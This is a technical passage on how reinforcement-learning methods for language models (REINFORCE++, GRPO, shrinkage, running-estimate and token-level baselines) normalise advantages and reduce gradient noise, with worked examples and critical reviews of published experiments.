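Hu and colleagues describe two algorithms under this name. The basic one needs only one response per prompt, so a batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 different prompts, whereas groups of four would cover 256. There may be no group to average over, so the baseline is the mean of the whole batch:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

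The algorithm first subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, summed from the current token to the end of the response, so tokens in the same response can have slightly different advantages. Hu and colleagues recommend this version for general preference training, where it roughly matched GRPO on a chat benchmark. It also works with several responses per prompt.

The other version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, is meant for reasoning and tool use. It samples a group for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean, and only then normalises over the batch:

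$$c_i = r_i - \mu_{\text{group}}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(c)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(c)}$$

The centred rewards $c_i$ already average to zero in every group, so subtracting their batch mean does nothing.

In the earlier example, two of eight responses to prompt A and seven of eight responses to prompt B were correct. If these 16 responses are the whole batch, the mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.496, or 0.385 after subtracting each prompt's mean reward. The table lists the resulting advantages and their sum for each prompt.

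| Method | A: each of 2 correct | A: each of 6 wrong | A: sum | B: each of 7 correct | B: the 1 wrong | B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 0.88 | −1.13 | −5.04 | 0.88 | −1.13 | 5.04 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 1.95 | −0.65 | 0 | 0.32 | −2.27 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0 |

### The cost of a shared mean

With the batch mean as the baseline, the update pushes down the responses to A as a whole and pushes up the responses to B as a whole. A's responses get low rewards mainly because A is hard, so this push carries no information about which responses are better. Score vectors average to zero, so the push averages out over many batches and the gradient is almost exactly unbiased, but within a single batch the push adds noise.

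The amount of noise depends on how much prompts differ in difficulty. If the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, the noise on a prompt with success rate $p$ is roughly proportional to the mean squared difference between the reward and the baseline $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2$$

The second term would be zero with a perfect baseline. With $b = 0.5625$, it adds 52% to the noise on A and 89% to the noise on B. A leave-one-out baseline computed from eight responses adds only about 14%. On a prompt that the policy never solves, a group baseline makes every advantage zero, but the batch mean still gives every response a weight of −1.13.

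Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in practice, when a model learns to call tools over several turns. A large share of its attempts can fail or be uninformative, and these can destabilise training. Subtracting the group mean helps because it removes the contribution of groups in which every attempt failed. The basic version makes more sense when prompts have similar expected rewards, or when covering many prompts is worth some extra noise.

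They also advise using rewards of −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1 with the basic version. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the same numbers for either pair, so normalisation doesn't directly account for this advice. Only the drift penalty changes, becoming half as strong relative to the reward because the gap between correct and wrong doubles. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a weaker penalty.

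### What a shared standard deviation changes

Dividing all the advantages in a batch by one number has the same effect as changing the learning rate for that step. In the example, REINFORCE++ with baseline therefore keeps the same balance between A and B as plain centring. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that scaling by a constant shared across the batch leaves the best policy unchanged, while scaling by factors that vary by prompt can change it.

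A shared divisor should also avoid most of the overconfidence that GRPO produced in forecasting. If a batch contains many events, only some of which occurred, dividing everything by the same number keeps the gain from a correct 99% prediction much smaller than the loss from a wrong one.

Hu and colleagues also argue that normalising over the batch is more stable, because if the responses to a prompt get similar rewards, the group's standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages explode. Dividing by a small standard deviation does magnify small differences in reward, but GRPO's advantages can't explode, because in a group of eight they can't exceed 2.65 in magnitude.

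Normalising over the batch allows much larger advantages than normalising within each group. Take 128 groups of eight, where only one group is mixed and it contains a single correct response. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives that response an advantage of $\sqrt{128 \times 7} = 29.9$. Such a batch would be very unusual, but a milder form of the effect is common. If 90% of groups are uniform, the rest get about 3.2 times the weight they would have if every group were mixed. Batch normalisation therefore takes larger steps on mixed groups when there are fewer of them, even though having fewer makes the gradient noisier.

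### The experiments in the REINFORCE++ paper

GRPO and REINFORCE++ were compared by training on only the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and testing on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95.0% accuracy on the training problems but 0.0% on the new ones, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per new problem, the reported chance of at least one correct answer was 0.4% for GRPO and 40.0% for REINFORCE++.

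Hu and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting by GRPO, but the numbers are weak evidence for that. An accuracy of 2.5% on 30 questions amounts to less than one question solved. The 40.0% is also hard to believe, because it is exactly 16 times 2.5%, the highest value possible at that accuracy. To reach it, the model would have had to solve 12 questions exactly once each in 16 attempts, although some of those questions must have been easier than others. GRPO had also fitted the training questions much more closely by the end of training. A comparison at equal training accuracy would show whether REINFORCE++ generalises better or learns more slowly.

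Two other experiments tested reasoning on larger training sets:

- **Logic puzzles.** In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver works out who is lying, and more people make a puzzle harder. GRPO was competitive with two or three people, but REINFORCE++ did better with four or more, including puzzles with eight people, which were outside the training distribution. The average scores were 62.1 and 55.7.
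- **Mathematics from a base model.** After training a Qwen model on the MATH dataset, REINFORCE++ led by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on AMC 2023, with eight attempts per question. GRPO led by one point on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training data.

All of these experiments used the basic algorithm with several responses per prompt, so they changed both the baseline and the standard deviation. They can't show which change made the difference.

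The tool-use experiment tested the version with group means. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model learned to write and run Python code while solving competition problems. The scores are accuracies averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2024 | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.66 | 21.87 | 16.97 | 17.70 | 24.68 | 22.58 |
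| PPO | 30.20 | 21.66 | 15.00 | 18.43 | 23.95 | 21.85 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 30.83 | 27.18 | 17.91 | 18.95 | 25.62 | 24.10 |

AIME 2025 accounts for 70% of the lead over GRPO. On the other four competitions, the average lead is 0.6 points, and GRPO is ahead on one of them. Averaging over 32 attempts removes most of the random variation in the evaluation, but it doesn't address variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

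The algorithms also penalised drift differently. Let $u = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log-ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. REINFORCE++ with baseline adds $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$ to the loss, while GRPO adds $e^{-u} - 1 + u$. Their gradients are

$$u\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 - e^{-u})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

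The two multipliers are almost equal while the policy stays close to the reference. But if the policy has made a response 100 times less likely, GRPO's multiplier is −99 and the other is −4.6, so one such response can dominate GRPO's penalty. Hu and colleagues credit their result to the combination of group means, batch normalisation and their penalty, so the lead over GRPO doesn't measure the effect of normalisation alone.

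### Comparisons that isolate the normalisation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested common reinforcement-learning techniques one at a time in the same training software. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. They evaluated the models on six benchmarks.

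One experiment removed the division by the standard deviation from batch normalisation. On easy problems, this made training more stable and improved accuracy. The policy soon answered nearly all of these problems correctly, so the batch's standard deviation became very small, and dividing by it greatly magnified the effect of the remaining errors. On hard problems, rewards stayed varied and removing the division made little difference.

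Another experiment subtracted the group mean and then divided by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy curves for both base models. Liu, Liu and colleagues combined this normalisation with a loss that weights all tokens in the batch equally, and called the result Lite PPO. It outperformed GRPO and DAPO, which collapsed after an early peak when training the smaller model.

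This is the most direct evidence for the REINFORCE++ recipe, but the second experiment had no run that subtracted the group mean without also dividing by a standard deviation. Removing the division by the batch's standard deviation had already helped on easy problems, so subtracting the mean alone might have done as well or better.

The results also come from single runs, since the listed settings contain one random seed and the shaded bands around the curves show fluctuation within a run rather than between runs. The same study reports that batch normalisation was sensitive to the scale of the rewards. But if every reward is multiplied by a constant, the constant cancels out of the formula, and the settings include no drift penalty for it to affect. Either some other part of the software responded to the scale, or the difference was chance, which would mean that single runs vary enough to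 mislead. Hu and colleagues cite Lite PPO as third-party validation, but the two papers share an author, Jian Hu.

Mistral, which had no method of its own to defend, compared normalisations for its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) describes runs that subtracted the group mean and then normalised over the group, over the minibatch (the responses used for one optimisation step) or not at all. The choice had no significant effect on benchmark performance or on how fast responses grew longer. Mistral used minibatches the same size as batches in these tests, so normalising over the minibatch was the same as normalising over the batch. It also discarded uniform groups beforehand, so they could not shrink the standard deviation. The results are training curves with no measure of variation between seeds, so they are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

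ScaleRL (2025), a larger study of how reinforcement learning scales, also compared the two standard deviations. Hu and colleagues report that its experiments used 16,000 GPU-hours and that normalisation over the batch was "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance". A slight advantage at that scale is compatible with Mistral's finding.

*SeeUPO* trains agents that complete tasks over several turns, and updates the policy one turn at a time, starting with the last turn. The table compares three ways to normalise the centred rewards, using a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. AppWorld tests agents that operate simulated apps, and BFCL v4 tests calls to software functions. The scores are average success rates over four attempts.

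| Normalisation | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Group | 62.4 | 58.2 | 60.3 |
| Batch | 63.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

Group and batch normalisation performed almost equally well, while training without either did much worse on AppWorld. The relative weighting of prompts can't explain this gap, because it is the same under batch normalisation and plain centring. Hu, Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to numerical stability. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward's contribution larger relative to the drift penalty, which this experiment included. If all three runs used the same penalty and learning rate, retuning both for the run without normalisation might improve its result.

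In their theoretical analysis, Hu, Fu and colleagues also identify a problem that batch normalisation does not fix. For a token in the middle of a response, the relevant baseline is the expected reward from that point on, but a group mean estimates the expected reward from the start. They show that this mismatch breaks PPO's guarantee of steady improvement when an algorithm clips each token's probability ratio. The problem affects both GRPO and REINFORCE++ with baseline.

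### When the division itself makes a difference

Two further studies compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with not dividing at all. They help show how large the effects of normalisation are compared with ordinary variation between runs, though neither tested the batch's standard deviation.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Dividing by the group's standard deviation reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60 but raised the 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.84 to 0.86. In the study's main experiments, average accuracy on the larger training puzzles varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between seeds, which is similar to the larger model's gain but far less than the smaller model's drop.

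The drop probably began with the reward for formatting. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1, and a correct solution earned another 0.9. The small model solved almost nothing at first, so its rewards were all 0 or 0.1. The standard deviation of such a group is at most 0.05, so dividing by it makes the advantages at least 20 times larger. The model then received strong penalties for badly formatted answers. These also made it less likely to end its response, so its responses grew longer and progress stalled. Park and colleagues checked this by training one run with just the positive advantages and another with just the negative ones. Only the negative run reproduced the long responses.

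Batch normalisation would not have prevented this at the start of training, because when no response in the batch is correct, the batch's standard deviation is also at most 0.05. It would help once some prompts produce correct solutions, because the larger rewards for those solutions raise the divisor for the whole batch. The result also needs some caution because small models in this study were unstable even without the division. Some runs learned only the formatting and never recovered, and Park and colleagues excluded unstable runs from their main results.

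In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, four GRPO variants on the 1-billion-parameter model had mean accuracies of 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO's small lead over standard GRPO is within that range, but the four-point gap between the best and worst variants is more than twice the largest difference between seeds.

Changing the learning rate mattered much more in the same setting. After 80 steps, accuracy was 52.6% at the chosen rate, 45.4% at about a third of that rate and 37.2% at three times it. Normalisation also changes the step size, though optimisers like Adam cancel much of this effect. If an experiment tunes the learning rate for one normalisation and reuses it for another, the difference in results may therefore come from the tuning rather than the normalisation.

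### Sharing a standard deviation among similar prompts

A compromise is to share the standard deviation among prompts of similar difficulty. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, Durian, for models that answer questions about images. Durian sorts the prompts in a batch into bins by difficulty and computes one standard deviation per bin, but each prompt keeps its own mean.

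It does this in two ways. The first sorts by the visual complexity of the image, measured by how evenly the variation between its patches spreads over directions. There are three bins: the simplest quarter, the middle half and the most complex quarter. The second sorts by the policy's confidence, measured by the log-probabilities of its own responses. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the two results and GRPO's ordinary advantage.

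Durian does not necessarily remove GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts. If every prompt in a bin had the same success rate $p$, the shared standard deviation would be close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which GRPO's divisor approaches in very large groups. Sorting prompts perfectly by success rate would therefore give GRPO's arcsine objective with less noise. Durian sorts by visual complexity and confidence, which are only rough guides to the success rate, so its weights should fall between those of GRPO and batch normalisation.

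Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model on 2,100 geometry problems. Adding Durian raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 56.9% to 59.2% with GRPO and from 57.3% to 59.3% with DAPO. The paper's headline improvement of 11.3% is relative to the untrained model. The main comparison lacks a run that uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, which would have shown whether the sorting is necessary.

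One test varied the number of confidence bins. With four bins, the setting closest to whole-batch normalisation, the average over five benchmarks is 55.9%, which is below DAPO without Durian. With 6 to 48 bins, the average ranges from 57.5% to 58.5%, with no clear trend. Finer bins may help, but random variation could explain much of a two-point gain.

### What developers use

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use all three options. DAPO keeps GRPO's group normalisation. Mistral chose group means with minibatch normalisation for both of its Magistral models, even though its tests had found no significant difference. *SeeUPO* uses the same combination because this preserves the balance between prompts and performed well. Park and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO and did not divide by the standard deviation in their main experiments.

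These recipes also differ in other settings that affect the size or balance of the updates. *Magistral*, for example, drops the drift penalty, discards uniform groups and divides the loss by the total number of tokens in each group. If a developer copies only its normalisation into a program that keeps the drift penalty and uniform groups, the reward's weight relative to the penalty will rise whenever mixed groups become scarce.

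## How can the baseline be made less noisy?

A group's mean reward is a noisy estimate of the expected reward because it averages only a few responses. Researchers have made it more accurate by adding information from other prompts in the batch, from earlier responses to the same prompt, or from the policy's internal states. These methods help most when groups are very small. Even the exact expected reward is not quite the best baseline for reducing noise, because some responses affect the gradient much more than others.

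### How much noise a better estimate can remove

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is $p$, the mean of $G$ responses has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/G$. For a success rate of 0.5 and eight responses, this is 0.031, so the mean is typically off by about 0.18. Halving this typical error takes four times as many responses.

These errors affect the gradient less than their size suggests. As in the earlier comparison with a perfect critic, a leave-one-out baseline with $G$ responses per prompt makes the gradient noisier by a fraction of roughly $1/(G-1)$. A perfect estimate of the expected reward would therefore remove about $1/G$ of the total noise, which is half with two responses but only an eighth with eight. The rest comes from the randomness of the responses.

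### Pulling each prompt's mean towards the batch mean

REINFORCE++ can use the mean of the whole batch as its baseline, which has little sampling noise but is wrong for any prompt that is unusually easy or hard. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine it with the prompt's own mean. For response $j$ to prompt $i$, their shrinkage baseline is

$$b_{ij} = (1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{i,-j} + \lambda\,\bar r_{-i}$$

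where $\bar r_{i,-j}$ is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean reward on all other prompts in the batch. For a batch of $n$ prompts, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}, \qquad v = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)]}{G-1}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Var}_x(p_x)$$

Here $v$ is the sampling noise in a prompt's own mean, and $s$ measures how much success rates differ between prompts. The appropriate amount of shrinkage increases with $v$ and decreases with $s$.

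Suppose a large batch contains equal numbers of prompts with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the policy answers each prompt four times. Then $v = 0.063$, $s = 0.060$ and $\lambda^* = 0.51$. The table lists the expected squared error of each baseline.

| Baseline | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.8$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Batch mean | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
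| Shrinkage | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.031 |

Shrinkage adds systematic error on the hard and easy prompts, but it removes a larger amount of random error. In the 1950s and 1960s, Stein and James proved that shrinkage always lowers the total expected error of estimating three or more means from normally distributed data. Rewards of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derived the best weight separately.

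The improvement holds for the total across prompts, but not for every prompt. If the policy never solves one of the prompts in this batch, the leave-one-out mean for that prompt is 0, which is exactly right, but the shrinkage baseline is 0.26. Every response to that prompt then gets an advantage of −0.26, which only adds noise.

An error in the baseline doesn't bias the gradient as long as the baseline is independent of the response it applies to. This is why the formula excludes the response's own reward from the prompt mean and the entire prompt from the batch mean. The estimate of $\lambda$ must also use only the other prompts.

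That estimate is too low on average because the program measures $s$ by the spread of the observed prompt means, which includes their sampling noise. The weight therefore rarely exceeds one half, even if all prompts are equally difficult. This bias seems to do little harm. On two sets of logic and arithmetic puzzles, the program computed weights of 0.43 and 0.41, close to the value of about 0.4 that gave the lowest gradient variance when Zeng and colleagues tried several fixed weights.

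### Does shrinkage improve training?

In the most direct measurement, Zeng and colleagues approximated the true gradient for Qwen3-4B-Base using 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics questions, then computed gradients from small batches of the same data. Compared with RLOO, shrinkage brought these estimates closer to the true gradient by 12.5% with two responses per prompt, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. They also report 11% to 67% lower gradient variance during training, but those figures compare policies that had already diverged, so the baseline isn't the only difference.

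To see whether this improves accuracy, they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems for 500 steps, using 64 prompts per step. The table lists the final test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 55.2 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| RLOO | 54.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| GRPO | 53.7 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
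| ReMax | 54.7 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 54.8 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
| Mean of the other prompts | 54.2 | 56.1 | 57.2 |

Shrinkage beat RLOO by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.3 to 0.9 points for these two methods, so each gap alone could be due to chance. But shrinkage came first at all three group sizes.

The experiments with larger models compared shrinkage only with RLOO. On mathematics benchmarks, shrinkage improved accuracy by a relative 2.3% to 5.5% with four responses per prompt. On geometry questions with images, the relative gains were 4.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In preference training with a reward model, the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a chat benchmark rose from 55.3% to 56.7%. The largest gain was on knights-and-knaves puzzles with four to six people, where the average accuracy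 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 49.8% to 65.8%. Such a modest reduction in noise seems unlikely to produce a 16-point gain, so some of it may be variation between runs.

### Why fewer responses per prompt can help

Shrinkage still requires at least two responses per prompt. Choi and colleagues show what repeated sampling costs when the total number of responses $B$ is fixed. If each prompt gets $G$ responses and the baseline is equally good in every case, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

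$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{G}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

$\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes how gradients vary between responses to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ describes how the average gradient varies between prompts. With larger groups, a batch covers fewer prompts, which increases the second term. One response per prompt would be best if a good baseline were available without a group.

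In a test with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one response each for eight times as many prompts. Both setups used fixed baselines from eight separate responses, so baseline quality was the same. The difference in gradient noise was larger when the prompts came from several subjects.

### A running estimate for each prompt

Training usually goes through the same prompts many times, so earlier rewards can supply the baseline. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, sample one response per prompt and keep two numbers for each prompt: $\alpha$, a discounted count of correct responses, and $\beta$, a discounted count of wrong ones. The baseline is the estimated success rate $\hat v$, and after each reward $r$ the counts change as follows:

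$$\hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r)$$

(These are the parameters of a Beta distribution, the standard Bayesian model of an unknown success rate.) The discount $\rho$ depends on how far the policy has moved since it last answered the prompt:

$$\rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}, \qquad 0.875 \le \rho \le 0.96$$

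where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two policies' probabilities. The constant $D_{\text{half}}$ is the divergence at which old evidence would lose half its weight if $\rho$ had no lower limit.

Before training, the policy answers every prompt eight times. Suppose two of the eight responses to one prompt are correct, so $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 6$ and $\hat v = 0.25$. If the next response is correct, its advantage is 0.75 before normalisation. The method subtracts the old estimate before updating the counts, so the baseline is independent of the new response. With $\rho = 0.875$, the counts become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 0.34.

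If the success rate stays constant, the running estimate eventually becomes as accurate as the mean of 15 responses at $\rho = 0.875$, or 49 at $\rho = 0.96$. But success rates change as the policy learns. After a sudden change, the estimate takes about five visits to the prompt to close half the gap at $\rho = 0.875$, and about 17 at $\rho = 0.96$. Because $\rho$ can't go below 0.875, each update keeps at least seven-eighths of the old evidence, even if the policy has changed completely. An outdated baseline adds noise but doesn't bias the gradient.

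Xu and Ding compared this method with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Both methods used 2,048 responses per step, but the running estimate used one for each of 2,048 prompts and GRPO used eight for each of 256. On five competition benchmarks, a majority vote over 32 responses was 63.8% accurate with the running estimate and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of a single response did not clearly differ, at 56.0% and 55.7%.

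The new method also normalises over the batch and samples prompts of medium difficulty more often, so even its better majority-vote result can't be attributed to the baseline alone. Removing the baseline while keeping batch normalisation caused a large drop on one benchmark, AIME 2025. Skipping the eight initial responses made early training unstable and lowered the final accuracy. A developer therefore has to generate those responses, although several experiments with the same model and prompts can share them.

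Training without groups also avoids waiting for a group's slowest response, which matters when a model uses tools for an unpredictable length of time. Xu and Ding report a 4.35-times speedup, but they measured it in a simulation that started 48 responses and kept the first 24 to finish. A real system that did this would train mostly on short attempts, which could bias it against tasks that require long ones.

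### Predicting the baseline from internal states

A running estimate is of little use for a prompt that the policy sees only once or twice. POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, instead predicts the expected reward from the policy's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. It uses linear regression on three inputs: the average hidden state over the last tokens of the prompt, the same average over the last tokens of the reasoning, and the policy's uncertainty about the tokens it generated. Generating the response already produces these values, so the prediction takes very little extra compute.

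The states after a response contain more information than those after the prompt alone, but they also partly reveal whether the response is correct. If the program used them to compute that response's own baseline, correct responses would tend to get higher baselines than wrong ones. Subtracting these baselines would cancel part of the difference in reward between correct and wrong responses and bias the gradient.

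POISE avoids this by sampling two responses per prompt and predicting each one's baseline from the hidden states of the other. It trains the regression the same way, to predict one response's reward from the other's hidden states. POISE calculates the baselines before it updates the regression on the new rewards, so those rewards can't affect them.

The second response is essential. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1% accuracy with POISE but only 40.7% when each response supplied its own baseline. A version that used one response per prompt and only the prompt's hidden states reached 47.5%, and PPO with a trained critic reached 49.3%.

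In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six areas, including mathematics, code and science. Every method had the same computing budget. The table lists average scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

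RLOO is the most informative comparison because it differs from POISE mainly in its baseline. It uses the other response's actual reward, which is either 0 or 1, while POISE uses a prediction that can be anywhere in between. POISE's better baseline added 1.7 and 1.6 points. RLOO did about as well as DAPO despite its much noisier baseline, which fits the argument for covering more prompts, though RLOO and DAPO differ in other ways too.

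### The baseline that minimises variance

All these methods try to estimate the expected reward. That is the best baseline only if the length of a response's score vector is unrelated to its reward. For a response with score vector $s$, the baseline doesn't affect the expected gradient, so minimising the variance means minimising the expected squared length of the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(r-b)\,s\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2\|s\|^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\|s\|^2\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]$$

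Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r, \|s\|^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

The best baseline is therefore a mean of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each response's score vector. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, credit this result to earlier work, including a 2004 paper by Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter.

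The difference from the expected reward can be large. Take the earlier one-parameter example, in which the better response has reward 1 and probability 0.9 and the other has reward 0. Their score vectors are 0.1 and −0.9, so the rare wrong response has 81 times the squared length of the common correct one. The best baseline is

$$b^* = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81} = 0.1$$

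With this baseline, both responses give a gradient estimate of 0.09, so the variance is zero, compared with 0.0576 when the baseline is the expected reward. Using no baseline is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, which did better than the expected reward in this example because 0 is much closer to 0.1 than 0.9 is.

A language model has very many possible responses, so the average lengths of the log-probability gradients for correct and wrong responses probably differ much less. If the average squared length were twice as large for wrong responses as for correct ones, and the success rate were 0.5, the best baseline would be one third instead of one half. Using it would reduce the noise by about 11%, assuming the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

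### A different baseline at every position

Calculating the length of each response's score vector would require a separate backward pass, the expensive step that computes gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* replaces these lengths with a cheap approximation and also lets the baseline change from token to token. Let $s_j$ be the score vector of token $j$. For a group whose only reward comes at the end, the baseline at position $t$ is

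$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad W_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j \le t} \big\|s_j^{(i)}\big\|^2$$

where the sums over $i$ include only responses that have reached position $t$. Responses with a lot of uncertain tokens so far count for more. If the wrong responses are the uncertain ones, the baseline falls below the group mean, so correct responses get larger advantages and wrong ones smaller penalties.

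To approximate the squared length, Li and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the model's final outputs, the logits, which determine the token probabilities:

$$\|s_t\|^2 \;\propto\; 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_{v} \pi(v)^2$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position, and $y_t$ is the token the policy chose. With two possible tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the value is 0.02 if the policy chose the likely token and 1.62 if it chose the unlikely one. The approximation is well justified for the model's last layer, where the other factor in the gradient has nearly constant length. For the other layers, it relies on the assumption that gradients pass back through the network without favouring any direction.

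The baseline is also optimal only under several approximations. The exact solution includes products between the score vectors of different tokens, which would take too much computation. Li and colleagues assume that gradients within a response point in similar directions, so they replace those products with squared lengths. They then leave out the tokens after position $t$, assuming that responses to the same prompt have similar amounts of remaining uncertainty.

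The practical formula also includes the response's own reward. In an ordinary group mean this only shortens the gradient by a constant factor, but here the factor varies between responses:

$$r_i - B_t = \left(1 - \frac{W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_k W_t^{(k)}}\right)\big(r_i - B_t^{(-i)}\big)$$

where $B_t^{(-i)}$ is the same weighted mean without response $i$. The most uncertain responses lose the most weight, which can change the direction of the expected gradient. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible because it shrinks as groups grow. It could matter more in groups of four, where the factor averages 0.75, and a leave-one-out version would remove it.

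The experiments used about 17,000 mathematics problems and groups of 16 responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Qwen3-8B-Base answered directly, while Qwen2.5-7B could run Python code over up to five turns. The table averages each method's peak scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Baseline | Direct answers | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| RLOO | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| Rewards weighted by number of tokens | 60.1 | 48.1 |
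| Rewards weighted by approximate squared length, whole response | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 61.5 | 58.4 |

SimpleTIR, which discards invalid attempts to use tools, reached 54.5 in the Python setting. Most of the gain seems to come from changing the baseline over the course of the response. Over whole responses, the new approximation reached slightly lower peak scores than counting tokens did.

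The bigger difference was in stability. With the other methods, gradients suddenly grew very large partway through training and accuracy collapsed, whereas training with the Optimal Token Baseline stayed stable. Li and colleagues attribute this to lower gradient variance, but they estimate that variance with the same approximation that defines the baseline, so the estimate isn't an independent check. With this baseline, groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens for direct answers and 68% fewer with Python.

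### Spreading credit with GRPO-λ

A different response to the problem of long answers is to change how much each token counts. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, start from PPO's advantage estimates, which combine a critic's prediction errors $\delta_t$ across later tokens. Changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{t-l}$$

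where $\pi_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$. Each prediction error now updates all earlier tokens, with an influence that fades with distance. GRPO-λ has no critic, so it uses GRPO's advantage $\hat A$ in place of every $\delta_t$.

This substitution removes most of what made the original useful. A critic's errors differ from token to token and can single out a mistake, but here they are all the same. With $\gamma = 1$, and leaving out clipping, a token with $m$ tokens after it gets the weight

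$$\hat A\,\big(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^m\big) = \hat A\;\frac{1-\lambda^{m+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.99$, the setting that worked best, this is $\hat A$ for the last token, $63\hat A$ for a token about 100 tokens from the end, and nearly $100\hat A$ for one much earlier. The update still pushes all tokens in a response in the same direction. Unlike a better baseline, this weighting changes the expected gradient, because a token's weight depends on how long the response turns out to be.

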